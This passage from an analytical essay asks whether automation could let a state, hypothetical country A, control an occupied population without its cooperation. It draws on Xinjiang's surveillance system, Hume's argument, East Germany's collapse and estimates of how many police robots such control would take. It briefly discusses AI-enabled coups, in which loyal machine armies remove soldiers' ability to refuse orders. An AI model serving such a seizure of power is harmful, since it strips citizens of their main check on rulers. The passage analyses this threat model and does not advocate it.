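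The most intensive example is Xinjiang, a region of about 24 million people where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use a data system that combines checkpoint, camera and phone records and flags people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's mobile app in 2019 and found that officials received orders through it to investigate those people in person and enter what they learned. The authorities advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in about a year from August 2016, and they sent over a million officials to stay in people's homes. The surveillance technology came with a surge in hiring, although some of the new staff may have been building a system that will later need fewer people.

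It was also expensive. Xinjiang's reported spending on domestic security nearly doubled in 2017, to about 58 billion yuan (roughly $9 billion). At the same cost per person, controlling 1.4 billion people would take about $500 billion a year, around half of A's defence budget in the economic example. And China was policing territory it already governed, with officials who spoke the languages and courts that obeyed the government.

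The false-alarm problem in the search for missile launchers also arises in the search for resisters. Suppose 25,000 people in a country of 25 million are active resisters. A system as accurate as the one in that example, which was wrong 1 per cent of the time, would flag about 24,750 resisters and 250,000 innocent people. If A arrested them all and one in ten of the innocent people then joined the resistance, A would have created about as many resisters as it had caught. Human investigators could clear most of the innocent people first, but A would then need much of the labour it had hoped to save.

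Physical policing is harder to automate than surveillance. A camera can identify a man who has cut a power line, but somebody still has to arrest him and repair the line. A state could use armed drones to kill saboteurs instead of arresting them. This might frighten people into obedience, but it could not easily make them run a factory well.

### Whether rulers will always need cooperation

David Hume argued in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, because they outnumber their rulers, and that rulers therefore depend on opinion. Even a tyrant who rules by force has to persuade his soldiers to follow him. The modern version of this view is that control rests on cooperation and legitimacy, which machines do not supply. Taxpayers, engineers, clerks and police can work slowly, hide information or stop turning up.

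The fall of East Germany supports Hume's view. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew about the protest, and the state had armed men ready, but the authorities did not order them to attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better surveillance would hardly have helped a government that already knew who its opponents were.

The opposing view is that this history is accurate but need not continue. Rulers have needed cooperation because only people could enforce orders and produce goods. If machines could do both, a strike would not hurt the ruler and no soldier would have to decide whether to shoot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's warning about AI-enabled coups rests on the same point, since soldiers have stopped past coups by refusing orders, and an army of loyal machines would not refuse. Liberman's evidence also partly supports this view, because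 it shows that a conqueror needs very little legitimacy if people are afraid enough to work.

The two views make different predictions about an occupied B. If cooperation is essential, A's cameras would lead to more arrests, but tax receipts and factory output would stay low, and control would weaken whenever local officials stopped helping. If automation can replace cooperation, the number of police and officials per inhabitant should fall as machines arrive, and mass strikes or desertions should no longer threaten the government. Xinjiang fits the first prediction so far, but no state has yet had machines that could test the second.

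The second view is right about Hume's argument, which depends on the governed being stronger than their rulers. Full automation could make that false. A ruler would still depend on the few people who command, repair and update the machines, and they could turn against him. But a few hundred engineers are much easier to watch and reward than an army. The people he governed would also lose their main protection, since a government that needs no workers has less reason to feed them.

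This kind of control requires an enormous number of robots. Suppose one robot can replace two guards because it doesn't need sleep. To replace the whole force in the 20 per 1,000 column, A would need 250,000 robots for a country of 25 million people and 14 million for one of 1.4 billion. Suppose also that A made 34,000 police robots in the first year, as many as the industrial robots American companies installed in 2024, and doubled its output every year. It would then have enough for the smaller country in just over three years and for the larger one in between eight and nine.

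In the first six months of production, A would make about 17,000 robots, enough to garrison a population of fewer than two million. By then its six-month lead would be over. The island would need only 500 robots, but A could garrison it just as well with 1,000 of its existing soldiers.
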